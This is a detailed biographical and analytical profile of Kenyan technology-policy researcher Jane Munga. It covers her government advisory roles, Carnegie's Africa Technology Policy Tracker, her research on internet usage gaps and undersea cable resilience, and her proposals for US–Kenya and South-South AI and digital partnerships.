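# Jane Munga: career and work on African technology policy and AI governance

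## Education, Kenyan government posts and the move to Carnegie

Jane Munga is a political scientist and former adviser to the Kenyan government who studies technology policy in Africa, meaning the laws, strategies and investments that help determine who can get online and what they can do there. She is a fellow in the Africa Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where she leads research on technology policy. According to her Carnegie staff page (*Jane Munga*), she also runs the Africa Technology Policy Tracker (AfTech), a database of African digital laws and policies. She sits on an international advisory body on undersea cables and has been a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

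Carnegie is a foreign-policy research institute in Washington, DC, which the industrialist Andrew Carnegie founded in 1910. Its Africa Program works on the continent's economies, politics and technology. The institute takes no position on policy questions, so the arguments Munga publishes there are hers and her co-authors'.

Munga's public profiles list degrees from two institutions in Tuscaloosa, Alabama. She earned bachelor's degrees in international studies and business administration at Stillman College, a small historically Black college. She then earned master's degrees in economics and management, and a PhD in political science and government, at the University of Alabama. Neither Carnegie nor the conferences that have published profiles of her give dates for the degrees or a dissertation title, so it is unclear what her doctorate was about or whether she finished it before she went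 into government. She speaks English, Kikuyu and Swahili.

### Two posts in the Kenyan government

Munga held two advisory jobs in Kenya. *Dr. Jane Munga*, Connected 2022's profile of her for a Kenyan technology summit, lists her as a former adviser in the ministry for information and communications technology (ICT) and a former economic expert at the National Communications Secretariat. None of her profiles gives dates for either job, and it is not certain which came first.

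The Secretariat advises the Kenyan government on communications policy, while a separate regulator, the Communications Authority, licenses and polices phone companies. *Communications Economic Expert job at National Communications Secretariat* (Great Kenyan Jobs, 2022) advertised a full-time post for an expert who would answer to the Secretariat's chief executive and be responsible for advisories. The listing appeared in June 2022, a few months after Munga had joined Carnegie, and her own duties may have differed.

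Her other post was closer to the top. A Cabinet Secretary is Kenya's equivalent of a minister, and Munga worked as an adviser in the Cabinet Secretary's own office. Anyone who compares her profiles will find three versions of the ministry's name, which makes it look as though she worked in more places than she did. The explanation is that the government kept renaming the ministry:

- In 2019 it was the Ministry of Information, Communications and Technology. Just Security, in *Jane Munga*, uses nearly this form.
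- By December 2021 "Innovation and Youth Affairs" had joined the title, as notices in the Kenya Gazette (2021), the government's official journal, show. Connected 2022 uses this version.
- After the 2022 election a new government came in and changed the name again, as Techweez recounted in *2022 a review through an ICT policy lens in Kenya* (2023). Kenya's Ministry of ICT, in *Top Management*, has it as the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy. Lawfare, in *Jane Munga*, places her in the office of the Cabinet Secretary "for ICT and Digital Economy".

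Lawfare's version is therefore an anachronism, since Munga had left for Carnegie months before the ministry took that name. The timing also makes it much more likely that she advised Joe Mucheru than Eliud Owalo, who became Cabinet Secretary only under the new government. Mucheru, who had previously worked at Google, held the office in 2019 and still held it in December 2021, three months before Carnegie announced her arrival.

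Carnegie and Connected 2022 describe Munga's work in general terms, and neither names a specific policy. Carnegie credits her with "shaping national and regional digital policies and frameworks" and says she supported partnerships with private companies and with groups of governments. Connected 2022 describes her as focusing on policies and strategies for the digital economy.

One of the frameworks Carnegie refers to may be the *Kenya Digital Economy Blueprint 2019*, in which Kenya's Ministry of ICT set out a framework for building a digital economy. Mucheru wrote in it that he hoped other countries would adapt it, which would fit Carnegie's reference to "regional" frameworks. But Munga's profiles do not connect her to the Blueprint, and without dates for her time in government, it is unclear whether she worked there when it was produced.

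### The Head of State Commendation

According to her speaker profile for the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning conference, Munga "led efforts to formulate digital policies" for Kenya's digital economy and received the Head of State Commendation from the president as a result. This is the strongest claim about her time in government, but her profiles at Carnegie, Connected 2022, Lawfare and Just Security do not mention the award.

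The commendation is a fairly common honour. Muriuki (2019) reported in *FULL LIST*, for the Kenyan news site Citizen Digital, that ministries, religious bodies, non-governmental organisations and private individuals can all nominate people. A committee in the president's office then advises the president, who makes the awards. The Head of State Commendation ranks last, below the Order of the Golden Heart, the Order of the Burning Spear and several medals, and has military and civilian divisions. The civilian list had 58 names in 2017 and 175 in 2021.

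No Jane Munga appears on the 2017, 2019 or 2021 lists of State commendations. *Full list of Kenyans set to receive State commendation* (Muriuki, 2017) gives the 2017 names, and the Kenya Gazette gives the 2021 names.

This is weak evidence against the award. She could have received it in another year, such as 2018 or 2020, or the government could have listed her under a different form of her name. Finding her on a list would confirm the honour but not the reason for it, because the lists only give names under a general formula about distinguished service. So far, the only source for the award is one speaker profile. The award is plausible, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. The claim that she "led" Kenya's policy work has no support beyond the same profile.

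### Carnegie and the agenda of 2022

Carnegie introduced Munga on 7 March 2022 with a short essay she wrote. Zainab Usman directed the Africa Program at the time. Fonteh Akum, formerly executive director of the Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, has since taken over (Global Democracy Coalition, *Carnegie Endowment welcomes Fonteh Akum as the new director*). Munga kept at least one formal tie to Kenya after the move, a seat on the advisory board of the Swahilipot Hub Foundation, a technology and arts centre for young people in Mombasa. Connected 2022, which already calls her a Carnegie fellow, lists the seat, but Carnegie's current page does not mention it.

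Munga (2022) began her essay in *New Scholar Spotlight* with what had gone well. Many African countries had connected more than half of their people, mostly through mobile phones. Online marketplaces such as Jumia were bringing millions of people to internet shopping and giving small firms new customers. Her main example was mobile money, particularly M-PESA, which she knew from Kenya.

The phone company Safaricom launched M-PESA in 2007. The "M" is for mobile, and *pesa* is Swahili for money. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a small shopkeeper, who credits the same amount to an account tied to the customer's phone number. The customer can then send some of it to another number through a menu on even a basic phone, and the recipient can turn the balance back into cash at a nearby agent. Nobody needs a bank account to send or receive money, which is why the service spread so quickly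 among people banks had never served.

A basic mobile money transfer does not need an internet connection, so someone can pay for everything by phone and still be offline. Munga described mobile money as "introducing unbanked populations to the digital world", and "introducing" is about right. Its success shows that people will take up a digital service that solves a problem for them, but it does not give them internet access.

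The rest is where her essay turned to the digital divide, the gap between people who can use the internet and benefit from it and people who cannot. Munga warned that the divide could keep Africa from getting the full benefit of the advances she had just described. She named three areas for government action:

- investment in infrastructure
- digital skills
- an environment in which people can innovate and do business digitally

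These deal with different obstacles, so a government could do well on one and still leave most of its people offline. A village without a signal needs a network, while a person who has a signal but has never used a browser needs training. The last item on her list is about whether there is anything worth going online for, which depends partly on whether local firms can build services and take payments.

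Munga wanted her research to be useful to the people who make such decisions. She promised "credible solutions" for African governments, development agencies and private companies, and said she would look at financial and educational technology, digital government and e-health. She expected gains in financial inclusion, food security, schooling, health care and government openness. The essay is a statement of intent of a few hundred words, so it contains no figures on the size of the divide and no argument for any of these expected gains. She also did not say which of the three areas should come first when money is short, which is probably the hardest question for a finance ministry.

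The essay, published almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, does not mention artificial intelligence. Munga's subject was still how people get connected and how they use the connection. In its more recent profile of her, Just Security lists AI governance among her main subjects, alongside Africa's digital transformation.

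## The Africa Technology Policy Tracker and research on internet access

Seven weeks after her first Carnegie essay, Munga (2022) argued in *To Close Africa's Digital Divide, Policy Must Address the Usage Gap* that governments had concentrated on building networks and now also had to make phones and data cheaper. She had not said in the first essay what a government should pay for first when money is short, and she came closer to an answer in this one.

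### The usage gap

In her argument, Munga uses a distinction from the GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators. The "coverage gap" is the share of people who live where there is no mobile broadband signal, and the "usage gap" is the share who have a signal but do not use mobile internet. In sub-Saharan Africa, the coverage gap fell from 51% of the population in 2014 to 19% in 2020, while the usage gap grew from 36% to 53%.

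Munga read the growing usage gap as a sign that policy needed a rethink. But the share of people using mobile internet also grew, from 13% in 2014 to 28% in 2020, counting everyone in neither gap as online. Among people who had a signal, the share using it rose from about 27% to 35%. The usage gap grew because networks spread faster than people took them up. A villager who gets a signal but has no smartphone moves from the coverage gap to the usage gap, though she is no worse off. Munga's main point still holds, because by 2020 more than half the population had a signal and did not use it, and more coverage alone would not bring those people online.

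Munga ranked cost first among the obstacles to internet access, partly because ministers and companies had done so at the Mobile World Congress, the GSMA's trade fair. Operators have an interest in cheaper smartphones, but the price data also support her emphasis on cost. For the poorest fifth of Africans, a basic internet-enabled phone cost more than 120% of a month's income. Sub-Saharan Africa also had the most expensive mobile data of any region, relative to the size of its economies. In Kenya, smartphone penetration was 55%, compared with 68% for feature phones, which cannot run most apps. Other barriers listed by the GSMA include skills, safety, a lack of relevant content, and access to electricity and identity documents.

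Munga proposed investing in affordable devices and data as well as networks. She did not recommend a specific policy, such as cutting taxes on handsets, or estimate the cost of one.

Four years later, Munga (2026) reported in *Africa’s Digital Infrastructure Imperative* that 36% of Africans use the internet, although more than 80% live within reach of a broadband signal. That leaves at least 44% of the population in the usage gap. The difference between this figure and the 53% from 2020 is not reliable evidence of progress, because the older figure covers only sub-Saharan Africa and comes from a different source.

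The figures for internet use in Africa, which come from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, are not consistent over time. Munga's 2022 article gave ITU's estimate as 33% for 2021, and Munga (2023) gave it as 40% for 2022. Any later fall in the estimate probably reflects ITU's revisions rather than large numbers of Africans going offline. *Connected but Not Yet Earning* quotes GSMA figures that put the worldwide usage gap at about 38%, so the problem is common elsewhere but more severe in Africa.

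### How AfTech sorts a document

AfTech, the database Munga runs at Carnegie, collects African governments' digital laws and policies. Munga (2024), in *The Africa Technology Policy Tracker*, set out the questions behind it: which laws and policies exist, where the gaps are, and whether different countries' rules could be compatible in a single market. There was no central collection that researchers could use to answer them, so Carnegie built one with the African Telecommunications Union, an intergovernmental body.

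The first summary, in December 2024, covered 555 documents from 35 countries and the African Union. By April 2026 AfTech held 1,034 documents from 54 countries and the Union, dated 1971 to 2026. Of these, 459 were regulations, 323 were laws and 252 were policies or strategies. Georgia Schaefer-Brown and Sylvester Quansah did the data collection for the 2026 brief. The team then classifies each document in four ways:

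- **Pillar.** This is the part of the digital economy that the document deals with: infrastructure, platforms (online services and payments), innovation (support for new firms and products) or skills. A document can have more than one.
- **Instrument.** A document is a law, a regulation, or a policy or strategy.
- **Origin.** It comes from a national government or from the African Union. Regional blocs such as the Economic Community of West African States have no category.
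- **Tags.** There are 25 of these, for narrower subjects such as broadband, data protection or digital payments.

Entries in the Carnegie Endowment's *Africa Technology Policy Tracker* vary in how many pillars and tags they have. A 2018 Algerian law falls under only the platforms pillar and has one tag, e-commerce, while a 2024 Zambian policy falls under all four pillars and has nine tags.

Documents like Zambia's have more than one label, so the pillar shares add up to more than 100%. In April 2026, 90% of documents had the infrastructure label, 40% had platforms, and 13% each had innovation and skills. Munga also reported that 57% of all documents had only the infrastructure label, which means 33% combined infrastructure with at least one other pillar. Because only 10% of documents lacked the infrastructure label, at least three quarters of those on platforms must also have had it.

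Munga concluded that infrastructure "dominates" African technology policy, but AfTech defines infrastructure very broadly. The category covers both physical infrastructure and "invisible" infrastructure, which includes systems that strengthen public confidence in the digital economy. A 2021 Beninese law tagged only as data protection therefore counts as infrastructure, as do many documents about postal services. The 90% figure thus includes many documents that are not about cables and masts. Munga's finding that infrastructure policy is "multilayered" and extends to trust and security is also partly a result of how the team defined the category.

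### What a count can show

AfTech is good at showing which digital policies exist and when they appeared. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, said the sector "genuinely needed" it because comparing digital policy in just three African countries used to take days of desk research.

The database can also show which subjects have legal force behind them. These were its totals in November 2026:

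| Pillar | Laws | Policies | Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 267 | 221 | 413 |
| Platforms | 136 | 149 | 98 |
| Skills | 10 | 107 | 8 |
| Innovation | 18 | 94 | 11 |

Skills appear almost entirely in policies, which usually set unenforceable goals, even though Munga's 2026 brief identifies a lack of skills, along with cost, as a main cause of the usage gap. The reliance on policies may be harmless, since a training programme needs a budget and teachers more than a statute. But AfTech does not track budgets, so it cannot show whether the 107 policies led to any training.

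Trends over time are harder to interpret because the mix of document types changes. The share of documents with the skills label fell from 19% in December 2024 to 13% in April 2026 because the team added 291 regulations, which rarely mention skills, along with 153 laws and only 35 policies. The drop is therefore not evidence that governments were losing interest.

Country totals are similarly hard to interpret. AfTech lists more than 40 regulations for Togo, many of them on narrow telecoms matters. The Democratic Republic of Congo, with more than ten times as many people, has three entries, all laws. Togo may govern its digital economy more closely, or it may split its rules into more documents and publish them where researchers can find them. In 2024, the totals ranged from one document to 63, for Rwanda.

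ICTworks pointed out that AfTech does not record who was shut out of the drafting of a policy, and that in African data protection the gap between the law and its enforcement is "the actual story". The tracker counts a data protection law that everybody ignores the same as one with a well-staffed regulator. ICTworks advised readers to check the tracker against civil society sources before drawing conclusions.

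Munga argued in 2026 that African digital policy is more integrated than it appears, because common themes emerge across the continent. But common themes are much weaker evidence of integration than compatible rules. For example, two countries can both have data protection laws that stop companies from moving data between them. Counting AfTech's tags can't show whether laws are compatible. Someone has to read them side by side, which AfTech makes much easier.

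### New demands on top of old ones

Munga used the dates and tags to divide three decades of infrastructure policy into phases.

From 1995 to 2005, governments mostly wrote about basic connectivity (extending networks, guaranteeing universal access and maintaining service quality) and older systems such as broadcasting and post. Between 2006 and 2015, they paid more attention to cybersecurity, data protection, digital identity, payments and e-commerce. From 2016 to 2025, data became a central subject, and governments began to write about cloud services, data centres and AI.

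The early subjects of broadband and the "last mile", the final link to the user, were still among the ten most common infrastructure tags in 2021–2025, alongside data, data centres and cybersecurity. Munga described the problem as "not policy neglect, but sequential and cumulative demand", because each new technology brings needs that governments add to those still unmet. For example, a country that has not finished connecting its villages now also wants data centres for AI.

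The tags are good evidence for the second half of that phrase but weaker evidence for the first. Governments clearly wrote about connectivity, but a government can publish a broadband strategy every five years and never fund one. With 36% of people online, that possibility is hard to dismiss. Munga asked whether the "policy momentum" could lead to construction on the scale required, and AfTech has no data that could answer her question.

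She concluded that outside investors should treat a country's data rules as part of any infrastructure project, because those rules determine what the infrastructure can be used for. She also concluded that international forums should keep connectivity on the agenda even as their attention moves to AI and its frontier risks.

### Undersea cables

Connecting more people also makes a country more dependent on a few cables on the seabed. *Beneath the Waves* (Munga, 2025) describes three stages by which the internet reaches an African user. The first mile brings it to the country, usually by undersea cable, the middle mile carries it across the country, and the last mile takes it to a phone or a building. Seventy-seven cable systems connect Africa, and Eritrea is the only coastal country without one. Landlocked countries connect over land through their neighbours.

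The world has about 150 to 200 undersea cable faults a year. Accidents, chiefly with fishing gear and anchors, cause 70–80% of them. Most faults happen in water less than 100 metres deep. Earthquakes and underwater landslides cause some of the others. Deliberate damage is rare in Africa.

Africa had three serious undersea cable incidents in 2024. In February, missiles struck a cargo ship off Yemen. The crew dropped an anchor and abandoned the ship, which drifted for nearly two weeks before sinking in a part of the Red Sea full of cables. Munga wrote that four networks were damaged, while *Managing undersea cable disruption in Africa* (Raji, 2025) reports three severed cables. In May, damage to two cables off South Africa disrupted the internet in Kenya, Tanzania, Uganda and other East African countries.

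The worst incident came in March, when four cables failed off West Africa and ten countries lost their connections. Raji attributed the break to an underwater avalanche near Côte d'Ivoire. Four cables provide little backup if one avalanche can break them all. Ghana and Benin recovered partly through a land link to Togo, where Google's separate Equiano cable comes ashore.

Munga put the cost of repairing the four cables at about $8 million. She also cited an estimate from the Nigerian news site Techpoint Africa that Nigeria alone lost more than $590 million in four days. Such estimates are rough, but even a tenth of that loss would be seven times the repair bill. The first repair ship took three weeks to arrive. The world has fewer than a hundred such ships. Three serve Africa, and only one, the *Léon Thévenin*, is based in an African port.

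Her recommendations fall into two groups. The first is about having another way to send traffic when a cable breaks:

- lay new cables along different routes, especially for countries such as Liberia and The Gambia that have only one
- connect cables to each other and across land borders
- spread out the landing stations where cables come ashore (all of Kenya's are in Mombasa)
- keep satellites as a backup, although they carry less data and respond more slowly

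The second group is about government. Thirty-eight coastal countries each make their own cable rules, and Munga wanted the African Union to lead work on a common framework. She recommended that each country have clear procedures for laying and repairing cables, and one office that companies can call when something breaks. She also wanted governments to keep fishing and other marine activity away from cable corridors, legally protect cables as critical infrastructure, and cooperate more between their own agencies and with their neighbours.

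Most of this is sensible and fairly uncontroversial. Munga credited much of the second group to guidelines from the International Cable Protection Committee, an association whose members include cable owners, manufacturers and ship operators. Her argument that high licence fees discourage new cables is less convincing. Kenya charges about $115,000 for a licence and up to $30,000 more upfront, while Tanzania charges $10,000 plus $400,000 for the first fifteen years. A single cable repair costs $1 million to $3 million, so fees of this size seem unlikely to determine whether a company builds a cable.

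Delay is probably the bigger deterrent. According to ITU's *Report of the Working Groups* (2026), permits for a transoceanic cable take six to twelve months on average, and in some projects the process continues almost until the cable is installed.

Cables also affect the usage gap because they influence the price of data. ITU cites Cabo Verde, where the regulator opened up access for competing companies after a new cable arrived. Wholesale prices in the region eventually fell from more than $1,200 per megabit per second to between $150 and $200. The cable alone might not have lowered prices, since an owner without competitors has little reason to cut them.

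### The advisory body on cables

ITU and the ICPC set up the International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience in November 2024. A Nigerian minister and the head of Portugal's communications regulator co-chaired it. Munga was one of the 40 other members, who worked unpaid and made decisions by consensus. Most of them represented governments, regulators or companies, and she appears to have been the only one from a think tank.

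She also joined its 63-member working group on connectivity and geographical diversity. The group considered who should pay for a backup cable that will not make a profit, which *Beneath the Waves* had mostly not addressed. ITU lists several of the group's answers, including mixing cheap public loans with private investment. Another is "anchor tenancy", in which a government promises in advance to buy capacity on a cable for many years, so the builder can borrow against that income. There is no way to tell which of these ideas, if any, came from Munga.

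Her influence on the rest of the report is just as hard to measure. The report cites *Beneath the Waves* on the shortage of repair ships. Like her, it recommends a single point of contact in each country and critical infrastructure status for cables. But she took the idea of a single point of contact from the ICPC, which helped to run the advisory body, so at least some of the overlap comes from a shared source.

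The members endorsed the recommendations in February 2026 and approved the full report on 10 July. The report is not binding, and its recommendations mostly "encourage" governments to take measures or ask them to "consider" doing so. According to ITU's *International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience* (2026), the approval also completed the body's two-year work programme.

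The following month, in *Subsea Cables, AI Infrastructure, and Africa's Connectivity Gap*, a Carnegie India podcast (Bhatt and Munga, 2026), Munga said that national governments and regulators now had to do the main work on the recommendations. In her view, West Africa has gone furthest in coordinating across borders, and the rest of the continent has yet to follow its example.

According to the podcast's episode notes, Africa has "only one dedicated cable repair vessel", which costs millions of dollars to mobilise. Her 2025 paper reported three ships serving the continent, so the notes presumably refer only to the one based in Africa.

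She was also pragmatic about Chinese-built networks. African countries already depend on Chinese phone towers, fibre and handsets, and she thought their policymakers should ask how to secure the equipment they have, whoever made it, rather than argue over east and west. Raji agreed that African countries are not in a position to choose sides, but he worried more about sabotage as the great powers compete, and proposed a joint African naval alliance to guard the cables. Munga's approach would cost less than a naval alliance, but it depends on regulators having engineers who can find weaknesses in foreign companies' equipment. The episode notes do not cover how a small country would get those engineers.

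## Proposals for technology partnerships with African countries

Many African governments cannot afford the networks, data centres and training planned in their digital strategies, so they look for partners abroad. Since 2023, Munga has written proposals for what these partnerships should include, most of them as advice to the US government.

### Digital Transformation with Africa

The Biden administration launched the Digital Transformation with Africa initiative (DTA) in December 2022 and pledged more than $800 million for infrastructure, digital skills and better regulation. The US government would invest $350 million and help arrange another $450 million in financing.

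In *How the United States Can Effectively Implement Its New Digital Transformation*, Munga (2023) called the DTA promising but thought it would achieve little without specific projects. She made three proposals.

Munga's first proposal was about the digital divide. New undersea cables were bringing more capacity to the coast, but the fibre backbones that carry it inland were clustered around big cities. She wanted the US to help finance backbones in rural areas, upgrade old mobile networks and support local manufacturing of cheap smartphones. A smartphone cost about 45% of average monthly income in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 2% in North America.

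Local phone manufacturing is the least convincing part. The manufacturer Mara Phone had already suspended operations in Rwanda and closed in South Africa. Munga knew this and asked only for feasibility studies informed by such failures. But a new factory without the scale of its Chinese competitors could easily produce more expensive phones, and a subsidy for buyers would directly reduce what they pay.

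Her second proposal was for grassroots innovators, particularly in rural areas, where many technology hubs offer little more than desks. Several US agencies had programmes that could help, but people in Africa had trouble finding them. She suggested a single programme with one name and an online platform.

The third dealt with digital trade. Many American apps work badly in Africa or not at all. YouTube Premium, for example, was on sale in only three African countries, while Boomplay, a Chinese music app that comes preinstalled on Transsion phones, had become the continent's most popular streaming service. On this account, China's lead in apps owes much to the absence of American companies. Munga asked US trade officials to find and remove whatever was keeping American services away.

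Munga and Monye (2024) reported in *Tracking Progress of the U.S. Digital Transformation With Africa Initiative* that, after a year, the US had invested $82 million in 29 projects, 22 of them in infrastructure. One agency had supported 18 feasibility studies. Munga and Monye recommended moving from studies to programmes.

Munga later judged that first year more harshly. In 2024, she and Monye saw "notable progress", but in *Resetting US Africa Foreign Policy in Trump 2.0*, Munga (2025) wrote that the DTA had "faltered" for lack of resources and cited the 2024 review as evidence of "minimal progress". The later assessment is probably more accurate, because although spending almost a quarter of the $350 million in a year is a respectable pace, feasibility studies do not themselves connect anyone.

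By then the Trump administration was dismantling the agencies behind the DTA. It ended the government's African electrification programme in February 2025, as TechCentral's *Trump terminates US-backed Africa electrification programme* (2025) recounts. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which led the DTA's work on skills, formally ceased to exist on 1 July, Devex reported. American Security Project's *The Unseen Cost of Dismantling USAID* describes much of the initiative as dependent on USAID's partnerships and its ability to coordinate other agencies. The DTA had lost the agency it depended on most, though it is unclear whether anyone formally closed the initiative.

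### Ruto's state visit

In May 2024, while the DTA was still running, Kenya's president, William Ruto, made the first state visit to Washington by an African leader in sixteen years. The two governments agreed to cooperate on cybersecurity, internet connections and semiconductor supply chains. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre at Naivasha, in Kenya's geothermal region.

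Munga (2024), in *A New Chapter in U.S.-Kenya Relations Links Silicon Valley and Silicon Savannah*, compared Ruto's visit to the "golden ticket" on *American Idol*, which lets a contestant skip several rounds but does not win them the competition. She argued that Ruto still had to turn the promises into national projects backed by institutions, skilled workers and long-term funding. She also told him to protect the projects from the "kleptocracy" that often afflicts big projects in Kenya.

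Kenya also risked getting caught between the United States and China. The Biden administration had brokered the partnership between Microsoft and G42, which gave G42 access to Nvidia chips and prohibited Huawei equipment. But Chinese investment had helped build Kenya's national fibre backbone and the Konza data centre, which holds important government data. Ruto said Kenya faced neither east nor west but "forward". Munga thought he would need considerable diplomatic skill to maintain that position.

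The data centre project has gone badly. In June 2026, Munga wrote that it "faces implementation challenges" and linked to a Semafor article from the previous month that attributed its failure to an energy shortfall. Her 2024 warnings had been mostly about politics and institutions, and she had treated the site's geothermal energy as an advantage.

### Cooperation among developing countries

The next proposal was for developing countries to work together without the United States. The chips, data and specialists that AI needs are concentrated in a few countries, and a government that rents all of this from foreign companies has little control over the price or whether the service continues. In *South-South AI Collaboration* (2026), Lakshmee Sharma, who studies technology and international affairs at Carnegie, and Munga argued that developing countries could reduce this problem by pooling resources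 and learning from each other.

Sharma and Munga began with two earlier attempts at technology partnerships, neither of which was a clear success. In one, which began in the 1970s, Brazil taught African countries the farming techniques it had used to transform its Cerrado savannah. Yields rose in some regions, but the methods also contributed to soil degradation and water shortages. Farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia then developed versions that used less water. Sharma and Munga concluded that a country needs its own expertise to adapt the technology it borrows.

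India's Pan-African e-Network linked African universities and hospitals with Indian ones for remote teaching and medicine. It suffered from delays, bureaucracy and confusion over responsibilities, which the authors attributed to its top-down structure. They expected such confusion to do more damage in AI, where the technology changes faster.

Their main current example is the IndiaAI Mission, which gives Indian firms and researchers cheaper access to computing power. It works like this:

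1. Private companies bid to supply and run about 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models.
2. The government decides who can use them and at what price.
3. It subsidises up to 40% of the cost for startups, researchers and universities, and all of it for startups that build foundation models, the large models on which other applications run.
4. Firms that benefit give the government a stake of roughly 2–4%.

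A startup that needs $100,000 of computing time would pay $60,000 with the 40% subsidy, or nothing if it is building a foundation model. If the startup is worth $5 million, the government's stake is worth $100,000 to $200,000, so saving only $40,000 would be a poor bargain. The scheme makes most sense for companies that need a lot of computing power.

The state controls access without having to buy and run the machines. But Sharma and Munga did not think smaller countries could simply copy India's approach. India has a large budget, many engineers and enough customers to bargain with infrastructure suppliers, while many poorer countries have none of these.

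They argued that such countries can copy the arrangement itself, in which public money buys a say over privately owned machines. Several African countries could do this together. South Africa already shares its publicly owned computing centre with researchers across southern Africa, though a neighbouring country that relies on it still depends on a foreign supplier.

The article ends with three pathways:

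- **Build on existing national programmes.** IndiaAI's staff could advise African officials on procurement and on shared computing, for example.
- **Create "practice spaces".** These would be temporary working groups in which the people who run such programmes solve one problem together, such as how to buy computing power or license language data.
- **Pool finance.** Countries could share the cost of infrastructure and negotiate with suppliers as a group, but each would have to commit money of its own first.

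The last pathway is the hardest because the countries that would gain the most from pooling resources have the least to contribute. Sharma and Munga acknowledged that cooperation without domestic funding could deepen dependence.

Six days later, at the AI summit in New Delhi for which they had written the article, India, Italy and Kenya announced a partnership to develop voice-enabled AI for Africa. The Kenyan ICT ministry's *India, Italy, and Kenya Partner to Drive Sovereign AI Adoption Across Africa* (2026) lists an Indian foundation and the Kenyan and Italian ministries as joint leaders. The partnership is close to what Sharma and Munga wanted, although Italy is a rich country. Given the timing, the article is very unlikely to have influenced it.

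### A Technology Prosperity Deal for Kenya

Munga had meanwhile been looking for a replacement for the DTA. In her 2025 brief, she advised the new Trump administration to put AI and digital infrastructure at the centre of its Africa policy, and predicted that its transactional approach would favour deals with individual countries.

A Technology Prosperity Deal is a non-binding memorandum between the White House's science and technology office and a partner government. The US signed its first with the UK in September 2025, followed by Japan and South Korea that October and Sweden in May 2026. Each deal promotes American AI exports, joint research and common standards, and adds subjects that suit the partner, such as Arctic cable routes in Sweden's deal.

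No African country had a Technology Prosperity Deal with the United States when Munga proposed starting with Kenya in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* (2026). Google, Microsoft, IBM and Cisco already have operations in Nairobi, and Kenya's AI strategy calls for partnerships with other countries and global technology companies. The American and Kenyan governments had discussed AI cooperation in February. Munga accepted that other countries could play the same role, and named Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa among those that might adopt either American or Chinese AI.

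Her draft has seven parts:

| Area | Examples from Munga's draft |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Exports of American chips, software and cloud services; advanced computing for Kenyan universities |
| Governance | Common AI standards; labour standards for data labelling |
| Skills and research | University exchanges; joint laboratories |
| Commercial diplomacy | Regular investment missions |
| Finance | Matched US and Kenyan funds; geothermal power for AI |
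| Regional strategy | Kenyan participation in Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains |
| Travel and exchange | Easier visas; more direct flights |

The US would gain customers, influence over standards and a base in East Africa. Kenya would get computing power, finance, training and access to a wider group of partners. Munga did not estimate the costs, and some items, such as upgrading Nairobi's airport, are only distantly related to AI.

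Munga answered several objections, including the criticism that these deals add little of substance to business that companies were going to do anyway. She replied that in Africa companies face fragmented rules, poor infrastructure and investment risks that they cannot fix alone. This is a fair argument for government help, but a weaker one for a non-binding memorandum. Kenya already had a recent statement of this kind from the Biden administration, the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*, which announced a partnership on AI, data flows and digital skills. Whether American agencies lend money matters more, though Munga did say that both governments should name the office responsible for each part.

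Politics could also interrupt a deal, as when the US paused its agreement with the UK during a trade dispute. Munga wanted any African deal kept separate from such disputes, with a working group that starts soon after the signing. Kenya would probably find this harder than Britain, which couldn't keep its own deal out of a trade dispute.

The two governments do not appear to have signed a Technology Prosperity Deal since. Kenyan officials discussed investment, data and responsible AI with the US embassy and the American Chamber of Commerce in July, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya, US boost digital cooperation*. Kenya's foreign minister and the top US diplomat for Africa prioritized trade, health care, critical minerals and security when they met in September, according to allAfrica's *Mudavadi, Garcia Chart Deeper Kenya-Us Cooperation* (2026).

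Agreements on other subjects have moved faster. Ngugi's *Why US has beaten China to clinch Kenya's Sh9.7tr minerals deal* describes a preliminary agreement on rare earths. The US has promised $1.6 billion over five years for Kenyan health institutions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya, U.S. Sign Major Pact to Boost Disease Surveillance* (2026).

Munga's draft would reduce restrictions on cross-border digital services, which could provoke the same kind of opposition as the health agreement. ICTworks reported that an early draft of that agreement would have given US agencies access to Kenya's national health database under American law. A consumer group sued, and the High Court suspended the data-sharing parts. The Court of Appeal temporarily lifted the suspension, with a final ruling due on 30 October 2026.

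Kenya has also approached technology companies directly. Its technology envoy met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley in July, Lusige (2026) reported in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation*. Whitehead (2026) covered the resulting declaration in September in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*. The declaration deals with skills, research, safety and public services, according to Nyambura in *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*. It overlaps with Munga's section on skills and research, but a company cannot offer visas or export credit.

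### Competition with China

Much of Washington's interest in African technology comes from rivalry with China. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), a paper on Kenya for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, starts from the view that the US should counter China's programme of digital projects abroad. The Atlantic Council's memo, *Developing an Africa-focused tech agenda for the United States to outcompete China* (Tucker, Matchett and colleagues, 2026), has a similar starting point.

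Munga bases her partnership proposals on what African governments want to build. In 2023 she warned DTA officials against "zero-sum framing". In *A U.S.–Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal* (Munga, 2026), she advised, "Frame for Nairobi, not Beijing". She wrote that year that a pitch about China might work in Washington but was less likely to persuade governments in Nairobi, Lagos or Lusaka.

Munga's case to Washington relies heavily on competition with China. In 2025 she urged the US to copy the way China coordinates its government, companies and banks, and to reverse Africa's "drift towards China". The 2026 paper cites China's $50 billion pledge to Africa and warns that delay would leave the market to competitors. This emphasis is understandable because she is writing for an administration that cares about China, but it may put off Kenyan officials who read the paper.

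Her disagreement with the China-first approach is therefore more about the message than the policy. It would become one about policy if the US asked Kenya to give up Chinese equipment, as Microsoft's partnership with G42 required. Pax Silica's members commit to "trusted digital infrastructure", and Munga does not say in her draft what Kenya would have to do about Huawei. Elsewhere she has advised African countries to secure the Chinese-built networks they have. Replacing them would be expensive, and Chinese brands accounted for 45% of Africa's mobile devices in 2022.

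### Whether the two 2026 proposals fit together

In February Munga wanted developing countries to rely less on foreign chips, cloud services and models, but in June she proposed a deal to bring more American ones to Kenya.

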